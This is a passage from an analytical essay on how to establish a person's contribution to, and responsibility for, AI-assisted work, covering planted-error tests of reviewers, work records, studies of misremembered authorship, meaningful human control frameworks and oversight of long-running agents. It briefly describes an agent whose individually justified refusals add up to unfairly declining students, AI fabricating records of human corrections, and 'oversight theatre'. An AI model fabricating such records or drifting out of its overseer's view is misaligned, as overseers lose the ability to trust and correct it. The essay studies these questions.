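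What we change also matters. If we replace the cat's boots with a hat, the picture will change, but this shows only that the user controlled what the cat wore. To test a claim about mood or composition, we have to change the reasons that supposedly produced that feature.

A person's choices are harder to replay than a program's output. After her choice about the drums, the songwriter made many more, each in response to what she had just heard. We can return the generator to its earlier state, but she now knows how the song turned out and which answer would help her case. If we ask someone else to take over from that point, we learn what that person would do, not what the songwriter would have done. A replay is therefore strong evidence about a single step but much weaker evidence about a whole song.

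It can also miss a contribution that the person was ready to make but didn't need to. If the system leaves drums out of the chorus even without her instruction, she may still have been ready to reject them had they appeared. To find out, we would have to keep her reasons the same and change what the system gave her.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Organisations can establish a reviewer's contribution by deliberately planting errors in some of the system's outputs and seeing whether the reviewer objects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) points out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known but hidden from staff. The paper proposes that AI companies test people who approve important decisions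 in the same way, and disclose how many deliberately flawed proposals those people override. No such company has published a comparable test of the people who review its AI agents' work.

The experts who rated teaching videos took a test of this kind. Dong and colleagues had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points before showing them, and analysed 26 of these. They had warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that some of the errors were deliberate. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the AI's correct scores. The second figure is needed for comparison because someone who disagreed with every score would catch every error. The experts noticed large errors more often than small ones, catching 55% of four-point errors and 29% of two-point errors.

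Dong and colleagues found that experts revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was altered, and conclude that experts often recognise bad output without changing their own ratings. But an expert whose first rating was right had no reason to change it. Most of the planted errors had no effect on the final ratings, perhaps partly because the experts had already committed to their first ratings.

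People who start from the AI's draft have no earlier answer of their own. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. A doctor's approval of a reply was therefore poor evidence that the doctor would have stopped a faulty one.

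In a planted-error study, a person who avoids an error has not necessarily detected it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI each diagnosed six written cases. Those whose AI advice contained errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with unaltered advice. The scores cover all six cases, so the harm in the three affected ones was presumably greater. But consulting the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% of the doctors did so, so some of those who avoided a planted error may never have seen it.

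Results also vary between people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time and the least experienced 19.8%. An organisation that wants to know how well a particular reviewer catches a certain kind of error has to test that reviewer on it.

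Some errors are difficult to plant realistically. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader must notice that something is missing. A reviewer who catches every false statement in a summary of an applicant's career might not notice that the software left out her best qualification. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. Reviewers may also behave differently if they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work.

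Even a realistic test measures only what a reviewer tends to do. If she catches 44% of errors of a certain kind, she was slightly more likely than not to miss one in the disputed decision. Her notes from that day, if she made any, could still show that she had examined the point.

### A documented record as evidence of tracing

Cao concentrates on tracking, while *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (posted in 2025, revised in 2026) uses tracing as the main condition for AI-assisted research in ethics. Loi argues that readers used to infer from a philosopher's prose that the philosopher had done the thinking, and that AI can now produce the same prose without that thinking. He therefore proposes that authors document how they worked. The record is adequate if it lets readers locate the human judgments, follow how the argument developed, and have reasonable grounds to believe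 that the author understood and endorsed the result.

Loi asks for five things:

- a short declaration of which AI models the author used and for what;
- an index that links each part of the work to the relevant records;
- the author's own argument that the record is adequate;
- process documentation, including a log of every substantive revision with the old text, the new text, the model and session it came from, and the reasoning;
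- development records, such as the instructions the author wrote before any drafting began.

Establishing a person's contribution to a single output combines several kinds of evidence. The author's argument is a later explanation, which readers can check against the revision log. The instructions show what the author wanted before the AI produced a draft. Because there is no equivalent of a replay or a planted error, the record can show that an author overrode the AI in some places, but not whether they would have noticed a mistake in the passages they accepted.

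Loi applied the scheme to his own paper, which AI models helped to write, and found a similar difficulty. He had approved some passages on subjects he did not know in depth, such as a reading of Sartre that he judged sound without knowing the scholarship as a specialist would. He compares this to the ordinary practice of relying on an expert co-author, and concedes that the framework does not settle how much understanding is enough. His version of tracing also concerns whether the author understands the text, not the system, so an author could defend every paragraph while knowing little about the errors the model tends to make.

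### What the records cost

Loi acknowledges that the documentation is a substantial burden and that nobody could write a coherent account of the work afterwards. He addresses this by having AI summarise each working session immediately. In his own case, the models drafted the revision logs and much of the remaining record under his direction. He keeps the raw transcripts and provides them on request, so readers of the archive mainly see AI-written accounts of AI-assisted work. Nobody has independently assessed whether this record is adequate.

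Loi points out that AI could also fabricate such records, generating a history with a convincing number of human corrections that never took place. He replies that different readers look for different things, such as corrected reasoning, signs that the questions were the author's own, or an inventive method, and he thinks no single forgery could satisfy them all. That may help in philosophy, where readers need not agree, but an employer or a court has to reach one verdict and will probably look for the same signs each time. Raw logs held by the company that runs the AI system would be harder to fake than a narrative, though they would not show whether the person had copied their prompts from somewhere else.

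Logs detailed enough to settle a dispute can also be used for surveillance. They contain abandoned ideas and foolish questions, and an employer could use them to measure how fast people work. People who know this may add needless edits to look diligent, or stop trying things that might fail. One compromise is to let people keep their own logs and deposit a digital fingerprint of each file with a third party. They can then show in a dispute that they haven't altered the file since, and nobody else needs to read it before then. Loi also worries that documentation will turn into "audit machinery", with bureaucratic compliance displacing the thinking it was supposed to make visible. It would make sense to ask for a full record only where the stakes are high or a dispute is likely.

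Detailed records also favour people who work in words. A music producer may know only that a mix sounds wrong, and asking her for written reasons might lead her to make some up. Cao allows such judgments to count if they show up consistently in what the person rejects, revises and redirects, and remain open to later reflection. We could check for consistency by playing her old versions, unlabelled and in random order, to see whether she rejects the same ones again. This check would not work for someone who recognised the first version as exactly right and stopped, because there would be no rejected versions to play.

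## Ownership without contribution, and contribution without ownership

Records good enough to establish a contribution take a lot of work to keep, and often nobody kept them. Someone judging a case may then have little evidence except whether the person feels that the work was theirs. But people can feel that something is theirs when they contributed little to it, which could lead us to hold Herbert answerable for a decision that the software in effect made. They can also contribute a great deal without feeling any ownership, so we could overlook an operator who shaped an outcome but sincerely believes that the machine did everything.

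### Remembering the AI's ideas as one's own

Source memory is memory of where an idea or text came from, rather than of its content. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested it on 184 adults who had worked with a chatbot. Participants tackled eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem they gave five ideas of one to three words, and later wrote a sentence explaining each idea. The chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so everyone produced ideas with and without its help, and explained some of each kind with its help and some without. For an AI idea, participants had to paste in the chatbot's words, and could then delete text but not type any.

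About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. Fewer than a tenth of participants had guessed that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the underlying idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself.

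| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants. Zindulka and colleagues also express them as odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. When people did everything themselves, the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were about 12 to 1. When AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds were 95% lower, at about 0.6 to 1, which means people were still right 38% of the time. When the person supplied the idea and AI wrote the sentence, the odds were 86% lower than when people did everything themselves, at about 1.8 to 1.

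Participants had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong about an AI idea had said that they came up with it on their own. When participants had written the sentence themselves, they claimed 62% of the AI's ideas, which is worse than guessing at random. When AI had written the sentence, they also made the opposite mistake, saying that AI had helped with 36% of the ideas they had thought of alone.

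People would make both mistakes if they judged an idea's source by the sentence in front of them. The test showed participants the sentences but not the original ideas, so someone who recognised her own prose could easily assume that the idea was hers too. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that working on an idea may also make people feel that they came up with it. Their design cannot separate these explanations, and the error might have been smaller if participants had seen the ideas again.

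Participants were still somewhat biased towards themselves. Averaged over the two kinds of sentence, they claimed roughly 40% of the AI's ideas as their own and attributed just over 20% of their own ideas to the AI. For the sentences, the two errors were equally common, at about 15% each. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that people falsely claim an AI's ideas than that they falsely claim its wording. A manager who puts a reason that software suggested into her own words would be in the situation where participants did worst.

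We can use the figures to calculate how much evidence such a claim provides. Suppose a colleague wrote a report herself, and we think it equally likely that the main idea came from her or from AI. A week later she says that the idea was hers. Participants in her position claimed 92% of their own ideas and 62% of the AI's, so her claim raises the probability that the idea was hers only from 50% to about 60%. If she says instead that AI supplied it, the probability that it did rises to about 83%, because people who had done everything themselves seldom credited AI with the idea. Crediting AI is therefore stronger evidence than claiming the idea, at least when she has nothing to gain by crediting AI.

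Her confidence would not help much. When participants had written a sentence from an idea that AI supplied, they rated their confidence about the idea at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end, they overestimated how many of their answers were correct, by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. They also said they remembered working on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen.

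These findings concern memory, however. Zindulka and colleagues did not ask whether participants felt the ideas were their own. Someone can remember that AI suggested an idea and still feel that working on it made it theirs. Participants also knew which words were the chatbot's when they pasted them in, so a report made that day would probably have been more accurate. In practice, people may also have a chat history to consult, which participants did not.

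### Illusions of having caused or chosen something

People can also be wrong about their contribution at the time. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had pairs of people move a cursor together over a screen full of small pictures and stop it every so often. One member of each pair was secretly working for the experimenters. On some trials this accomplice forced the cursor to stop at a particular picture, such as a swan, and the real participant heard the word "swan" through headphones. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they heard the word a few seconds beforehand than if they heard it half a minute before or just afterwards. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people feel they caused an event when a fitting thought comes shortly before it and they see no other obvious cause.

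A writer may be in a similar position when software offers a phrase just as she is thinking of it. The phrase's appearance feels like her doing. In her case the feeling may be partly right, since she might have typed the same words anyway. The feeling would be mistaken if an earlier suggestion from the software had given her the thought.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated a related illusion they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap and went on to explain the choice. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

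This is awkward for anyone who relies on later explanations as evidence. A producer asked why she kept a melody could give a sincere, specific answer about one she had actually rejected. But little depended on the choice between two strangers' faces, and people looked at them only briefly. Someone who has spent a week comparing applicants would presumably notice if the wrong one were hired.

### Feeling less responsible with only one option

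In the memory experiment, participants gave AI partial credit for many ideas that were entirely their own, which is one form of contribution without ownership. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) looked for another form in human oversight, where a person monitors an AI system and can correct or stop it. In an online experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone, each watching ten 40-second flights. Thirty seconds into each flight, a sound announced a critical situation, such as a low battery or strong wind. When the video stopped, six actions appeared, such as landing or flying higher, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

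In the first nine flights, one of the available actions always saved the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Those with only one available action, and so no meaningful choice, agreed less than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. The one-action group also gave lower ratings for having caused the crash and for having been able to foresee and understand it.

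The statement refers to "the crash of the drone" without saying which one, so agreement with it does not show that people with a choice felt responsible for something they could not have prevented. They had crashed more drones in the first nine flights, and someone who picked the wrong action in the fourth flight could truthfully agree that they were responsible for a crash. People with one action could hardly crash a drone in the first nine flights unless they failed to select that action, and fewer than 2% of all decisions were deliberate refusals. For most of them the unavoidable crash was probably the only one, in which case their low ratings were accurate.

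Even participants who were thinking of the last flight may have answered reasonably. Some of the actions looked plausible, so a participant who had chosen among several had reason to think that another might have worked. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), states that a successful action was always available, which fits only the first nine flights.

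The earlier paper also helps to explain why it made no difference whether people had two actions or six. When the AI system narrowed the choice to two or four actions, the wrong ones it left were those that people in a previous study had chosen most often. Participants with two actions were no more accurate than those with six, so the outcome depended about as much on their judgment. People seem to have felt responsible when their selection could change what happened, regardless of how many actions they had. On this interpretation, their feeling of responsibility matched their contribution fairly well.

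In the experiment, rejecting every action could not save the drone, and Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice. The experiment therefore did not include the case that matters most for oversight, in which the only action offered is wrong and rejecting it would prevent the harm. An operator in that position has real power over the outcome. If she felt as little responsibility as the participants with one action did, she would be mistaken, and on the capacity reading of the tracing condition, not feeling responsible would not excuse her.

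*Give Me a Choice* provides better evidence that a feeling can change while a person's role stays the same. Participants with one action felt less autonomous than the others, and the difference grew over the ten flights, although the interface never changed. Autonomy is not the same as responsibility or ownership, but if feelings of responsibility and ownership fade in a similar way, an operator might describe identical work differently in her first week and a year later.

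People with no official say in a decision can also find ways to influence it. Faas and colleagues describe a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main job was to enter information into an AI system and pass on its decision to applicants. Some officers began manipulating the information to change the decision. Comparing the system's recommendations with the final decisions would show that the officers followed the system every time, even in cases where they had determined the outcome themselves.

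### Feeling ownership and declaring authorship

Signing a work is a public act, and people may do it for reasons that have little to do with how they feel about the work. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure both for text that an AI system had personalised, or appeared to have personalised, to its user. In July 2022, 30 people each produced four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose one of three AI-written ones, and accepted an AI-written one unchanged. They then posted all four on a website with an empty field for the author's name.

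Participants later marked their answer to "To whom should this text belong" on a line from "me" to "AI". They placed the mark much closer to "AI" for all three kinds of AI postcard than for the one they had written themselves. But for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 had named the AI as an author, and most had put only their own name. This is the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people do not consider themselves the owners of an AI-written text but do not publicly credit the AI either.

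The question is not ideal because it asks who should have the text, which is partly a moral question, rather than whether the text feels like "mine". The answers also hardly reflected differences in contribution. People felt more in control when they could edit a postcard than when they chose or simply received one, but their ownership ratings did not differ significantly across the three conditions. With 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

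In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Draxler and colleagues ran a second experiment with 96 people, who received finished postcards and contributed nothing to the text. This time they chose the author from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3", the model that wrote the text, and 71 of the 96 named the AI. Much of the change probably came from the list, which made it clear that an AI was an acceptable answer, though the participants and the task were also different. Feeling that a postcard belonged to the AI was only weakly correlated (0.24) with naming the AI as an author.

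Each participant also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 of the 96 credited a human ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues report a highly significant difference between crediting the AI and crediting Sasha, but their test statistic of 31.9 cannot come from counts of 71 and 79, which allow at most 8. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the postcards when they thought the writer was an AI, although they had contributed nothing in either case. All the postcards came from the same set of AI-written texts, so the difference in ownership came from what participants believed about the writer.

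Participants' reasons suggest that people who put their name on a postcard often do not mean to claim that they wrote it. Some compared the AI to a word processor. One thought it was fine not to mention the AI as long as the sender had reviewed the text, and another feared that friends would be offended.

Later work has not always found the same gap. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55 computer science students who each had half an hour for three programming problems. 29 could use ChatGPT, and 26 could use only Google with its AI features switched off. Afterwards, the students said what percentage of the code they felt was theirs, averaging 45% with ChatGPT and 81% without it. On a standard psychological ownership scale from 1 to 5, with statements such as "This is MY code", the averages were 2.9 and 4.3.

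In this study, declared authorship fell along with the feeling of ownership. When asked how they would credit the code if they published it, only two of the 29 ChatGPT users called themselves the sole developer. Sixteen would have thanked ChatGPT or listed it as a secondary developer, and eleven would have listed it as an equal or main one. In the other group, half claimed sole authorship.

The students had little reason to hide the AI's part, because they were answering a private questionnaire about an imaginary publication. The questionnaire also gave them seven options and defined each role. Participants in Draxler and colleagues' first study, by contrast, had to think of crediting the AI themselves, and then do it on a website. The ghostwriter effect therefore seems to depend heavily on how people are asked and who will see the answer. The type of work may matter too. Bergh and colleagues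 cite a 2024 study by Wasi and colleagues in which people felt less ownership of AI-assisted creative writing, such as poems, than of technical writing, such as emails. People in that study were also willing to claim authorship of text they did not feel they owned.

Bergh and colleagues came close to comparing ownership with contribution directly. They observed that 15 of the ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it, but they did not report ownership separately for the two groups. The ChatGPT users' estimates of their own share of the code varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. We would expect this if those who pasted claimed very little of the code and the others claimed most of it, but we cannot confirm this from the published averages.

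### When the feeling follows contribution

*Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of writing with language models, notes that few researchers have systematically examined both how much people contribute and how much they think they contribute. The existing results are still reasonably consistent if we separate large differences in contribution from small ones.

People usually feel less ownership when a machine takes over a large part of the work, as the programming students and the postcard writers did. In Zhang and colleagues' study, writers who took about 30% of their text from AI suggestions rated their ownership roughly a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than when they wrote alone. Part of that drop may come from the type of text, because they wrote an email alone, but a proposal and a cover letter with AI. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people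 writing with AI felt less ownership the less of the text they wrote. Douer and Meyer's quality inspectors also rated their contribution roughly in line with their measured influence, at least as groups.

People in these studies answered soon after finishing, and it was fairly obvious what the machine had done. The memory experiment suggests that both conditions matter. After a week, people still identified the source correctly about 79% of the time when AI had both supplied the idea and written it up, but they were usually wrong when they had written up the AI's idea themselves. Much real work with AI combines AI ideas and human writing in this way.

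The feeling of ownership is a much less reliable guide to small differences in contribution, because other features of the work can outweigh them. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites research in which people felt more ownership when they inserted AI suggestions by hand than when the software did it for them. Pasting takes some effort and a decision about where the words go, but it does not make the words one's own. The paper also cites a study in which suggestions of whole paragraphs reduced ownership more than suggestions of single sentences. That is consistent with a real difference in contribution, but an interface that delivered a paragraph one sentence at a time might avoid much of the loss without giving the writer any more to do.

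Personalisation's effect on ownership is harder to predict. In Zhang and colleagues' study, writers felt more ownership when the suggestions imitated their style, even though they took more text from the AI. In Draxler and colleagues' postcard study, personalisation made no detectable difference. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalised AI undermined writers' sense of ownership. Since personalisation can apparently increase feelings of ownership, reduce them or have no effect, we should not read much into a modest difference in ownership between users of two tools.

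*AI Personalization Paradox* also asks writers separately whether AI contributed to the core ideas, the organisation and the wording. These questions are more informative than a single rating of how far the text is "mine". Someone who accepted an AI system's argument and rewrote every sentence could report exactly that, whereas a single rating would not show which part she had in mind.

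## Checking that someone understands the system and expects to answer for it

A person can shape an output from start to finish and still fail the tracing condition. A record of the songwriter's choices doesn't show what she understands, or could understand, about her music generator's capabilities and the possible effects of using it, or about her answerability for those effects. For a past decision, it is usually enough that the person could have known these things, but an organisation choosing someone to answer for a system should find out what they actually know.

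### What the person must be able to predict

Nobody has to be able to build a system in order to satisfy (a). But people who will answer for a system should be able to predict how it will behave where they use it, which can be very demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, on what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon:

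- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be nearby;
- whether it can comply with humanitarian law in that particular place;
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision;
- whether the general's staff could deactivate it immediately;
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take control of it;
- how well trained its operators are.

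Most of these questions are about the circumstances of use, so the general could not answer them from the manufacturer's figures alone. The same is true of hiring software. Suppose it misjudges 5% of applicants overall. It might misjudge 32% of a group that makes up a tenth of the applicants, and only 2% of everyone else. An executive who knew only the overall figure would not understand the effect that mattered to April.

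We can test this kind of understanding by giving people past cases and hiding the system's output. For each case, they estimate how likely the system is to be right, explain what might mislead it, and say what would make them refuse its recommendation. Someone who answers "95%" every time may know the system's average accuracy but can't tell which outputs to distrust. A planted error tests something slightly different, because a reviewer may catch it by knowing the subject well, even if they know little about the system. The prediction test also suits people like the analyst at Herbert's company, who approved the software but reviews none of its recommendations.

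How well people choose which outputs to reject also depends on the information the system gives them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made decisions with advice from one of five versions of an AI system. Four versions were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Among these, people's final decisions were right 67% of the time with the version whose confidence was uninformative and 78% with the one whose confidence was almost perfectly informative. The fifth version was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence was also almost perfectly informative, and its users reached 78% too. Each version had only 21 to 23 users. Still, when a reviewer accepts bad outputs, we should check whether the designers gave her a way to recognise them before concluding that she was careless.

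### How well people judge work they do with AI

Recent experiments suggest that asking people whether they understand a system, though easier, would give unreliable answers. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once for each problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone solved 13.7, and a larger group who had worked without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

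They were not much better at telling which of their answers were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. If we picked one right and one wrong answer at random from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if we guessed. A reviewer's assurance that she would have noticed a mistake therefore deserves little weight.

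Participants' beliefs about ChatGPT are the most relevant to (a). On average, they estimated beforehand that it would solve 16.5 of the 20 problems on its own, and afterwards they raised this to 17.7, which was further from the truth. Some people evidently gave impossible answers above 20, which distorts both averages, but the estimates also rose in the two performance groups whose answers look plausible. Working with the system seems to have made people's beliefs about it less accurate, probably because nobody told them which answers were wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) also links shallow self-evaluation to a lack of feedback and a poor understanding of AI's limits. Long experience with a tool is therefore weak evidence for (a) unless the person also learned how its outputs turned out.

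General knowledge of AI does not replace that feedback. Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more, though the correlation was weak (0.21). Fernandes and colleagues replicated their main results with 452 people, this time paying them for accurate self-assessment.

The ChatGPT model in that study is long out of date, and a current one would make far fewer mistakes on such problems. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) used the newer GPT-5 but chose ten problems of which it got only half right. People who saw just its answers solved 6.2 problems and thought they had solved 7.9. A second group, who also saw a summary of its reasoning, trusted the system more but had similar results, at 6.1 and 8.1. A third group read the full reasoning of a different model before they could see its answer. They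 solved only 5.5 problems but also thought they had solved 7.9. Because the model was different, we can't be sure that the longer reasoning caused the worse scores, but it clearly did not help people judge their own performance.

The choice of problems made this a hard test, since participants had good reason to expect GPT-5 to be right more than half the time. But (a) similarly requires people who have seen a system succeed many times to recognise the unusual kind of case in which it fails. Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking users for their own reasoning before showing them the model's.

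People sometimes underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores out of six on a final test. On average, their predictions were between half a point and one point too low, whether or not they had worked with AI. We therefore cannot correct people's self-assessments by assuming that everyone who uses AI is overconfident, and have to test what they know instead.

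### Expecting to answer for an output

Checking (b) requires a different kind of evidence. The person should be asked who could suffer from the output, who would be entitled to complain, and what they themselves would have to explain. Asking whether the output feels like "mine" does not provide this evidence, because people can have that feeling without expecting to answer for anything, or the reverse.

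The blame that people expect must also be legitimate. A nurse may expect her hospital to blame her for every mistake its software makes, and think this unfair because she has no power to reject the software's output. She may well be right, in which case the hospital needs to change her role, and teaching her to accept the blame would not help.

A signed declaration of responsibility shows only that the organisation told someone about their role. After something has gone wrong, people have a reason to deny that they expected to answer for it. Their earlier actions are better evidence. Someone who asked for error rates, arranged cover for her absences and once refused to approve an update was probably taking her role seriously, even if she later says otherwise.

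Research on driving has begun to compare people's reports with their behaviour in this way. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that methods are lacking for directly evaluating whether the interaction between drivers and automation supports meaningful human control. It proposes combining questionnaires and drivers' comments with measures of how they drive, and tries this on cars in which the driver and the automation steer together or take turns. The comparison with behaviour is the valuable part, because drivers may feel in control when they are not.

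### When different people hold the two halves

The two kinds of understanding can also belong to different people. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers know a weapon's limits, while the commanders overestimate it but accept responsibility for its use. This could lead to harm if, for example, the weapon often misclassifies tractors as armoured vehicles in heavy rain.

| | Knows about the fault (a) | Expects to answer for an attack (b) |
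|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Yes | No |
| Commander | No | Yes |

On a wet day near farmland, the commander can see the rain and knows that he will have to answer for the attack, but he has no reason to hold back. The programmers would recognise the danger at once if they thought about that attack, but they don't consider the decision to attack their concern. To prevent the harm, the same person must recognise the fault and see it as their duty to do something about it.

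Whether tracing fails here depends on why the commander does not know about the fault. If he didn't read a clear manual, he still satisfies (a). But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute the commanders' mistake to insufficient training or experience. In that case, we should look for whoever decided to give these commanders the weapon, and ask whether that person knew its limits and expected to answer for the decision. If no such person exists, there is a responsibility gap.

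The army could close the gap by training the commanders or by making the programmers accept responsibility for attacks. Training the commanders is usually better because they can act on what they learn. Programmers who have no say over attacks could not prevent one, however responsible they felt. They could fairly answer for something narrower, such as whether they warned the commanders about the rain.

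### Schemes for assessing tracing

Researchers have tried to turn tracing into something that engineers and managers can check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a system of people and AI agents should have four properties:

- it has an explicitly defined domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate;
- the people and the AI agents have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, for example of the task and of each other's abilities;
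- each person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system;
- explicit links connect what the AI agents do with the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

They discuss a company that uses AI to score job applicants' recorded video interviews on facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The company sets the pass mark and believes the system is less prone to bias than people are, but neither it nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores. The pass mark links the rejections to someone at the company who has the authority to change it. But if that person does not know what the scores reflect, they lack the understanding that (a) requires. The developers trained the system on interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations, so it may favour applicants who resemble people the company already rates highly.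 An assessor would need to find out whether anyone knows this and has the power to act on it. The four properties help identify what is missing but do not specify how much understanding is enough.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) proposes a framework for any kind of autonomous system. The framework divides a system into components and relates them to people and organisations at different distances from the technology. Calvert criticises an earlier framework for weapons because it considers only the operator, when many other people influence what a weapon does. Looking beyond the operator suits tracing, since the person who satisfies the condition need not be the operator. However, Calvert summarises tracing as the presence of people who can exert control and who bear moral responsibility, without mentioning what they understand.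 An organisation that relied on this summary could name a responsible person for every component without testing what those people knew.

*A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) develops a scoring scheme that does include understanding, and applies it to a car that either a person or the automation can drive. Assessors rate everyone involved from 0 to 5 on four aspects and keep the highest score on each. They then work through these scores in order, lowering the running score whenever the next one is below it.

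| Aspect | Running score |
|---|---|
| Exertion of operational control | 5 |
| Involvement of a person | 4 |
| Ability to understand and use the system | 2 |
| Ability to understand one's moral responsibility | 2 |

The car's final score is 2 out of 5. Someone or something was clearly controlling the car, and people were involved, but their understanding was poor. The scores are the assessors' judgments, so another team might have scored the same car differently.

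A more serious problem is that the highest scores can come from different people. Suppose the programmers in the weapon example score 5 for understanding the system and 1 for understanding their responsibility, while the commanders score 1 and 5. If the other two aspects also score 5, the weapon gets full marks, although nobody satisfies the tracing condition. To correct this, we could take the lower of each person's two scores for understanding, then use the highest of those. The programmers and the commanders would each score 1, so the weapon would too.

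### Agents that act over long periods

These checks work best when a system produces separate outputs that someone can accept or reject, but AI agents may take thousands of small actions with little supervision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Each time the agent declines a meeting with a student, there is a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict. But students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week the agent has declined far more meetings with students than with anyone else. The leader would object to this pattern, but she could not see it in any one message, and reading every message would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

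Anticipatory oversight moves much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. She first writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand control back to a person. After the agent has worked within this agenda, she looks for patterns in its actions and revises the agenda, perhaps by giving students priority over journalists.

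To satisfy (a), she therefore has to understand the likely combined effect of the agent's actions. We could test this by asking her before a trial run which people the agent will turn away most often, then comparing her answer with the log. We could also give her an old log containing a known problem and see whether she finds it. She can do this only if the log is readable, and no one has time to read a million explanations. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also requires that the agenda can express reasons and exceptions, and that her revisions reliably change what the agent does. It concludes that current systems do not appear to meet these requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents until systems do.

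The account also extends (b) to harms that are nobody's fault. Suppose the leader wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the logs carefully, but the agent exposed a colleague's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that she has nothing to answer for because she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* follows its co-author Maximilian Kiener in replying that her earlier opportunity to take precautions against this type of harm is enough to make her answerable. The colleague can demand an explanation from her, but she does not deserve blame if she can justify or excuse what she did.

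If the agent ignored a sound agenda, the company that provided the agent must answer too. The leader and the company can each be fully answerable, because holding one responsible does not reduce the other's responsibility.

Agendas and inspection records can look like control when nobody is exercising any. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* calls this "oversight theatre". For example, it would be suspicious if a leader had inspected a busy agent's logs every week for a year and never changed the agenda. The account also covers only one person supervising one or more agents. When several people share the supervision, the understanding can again be divided among them.

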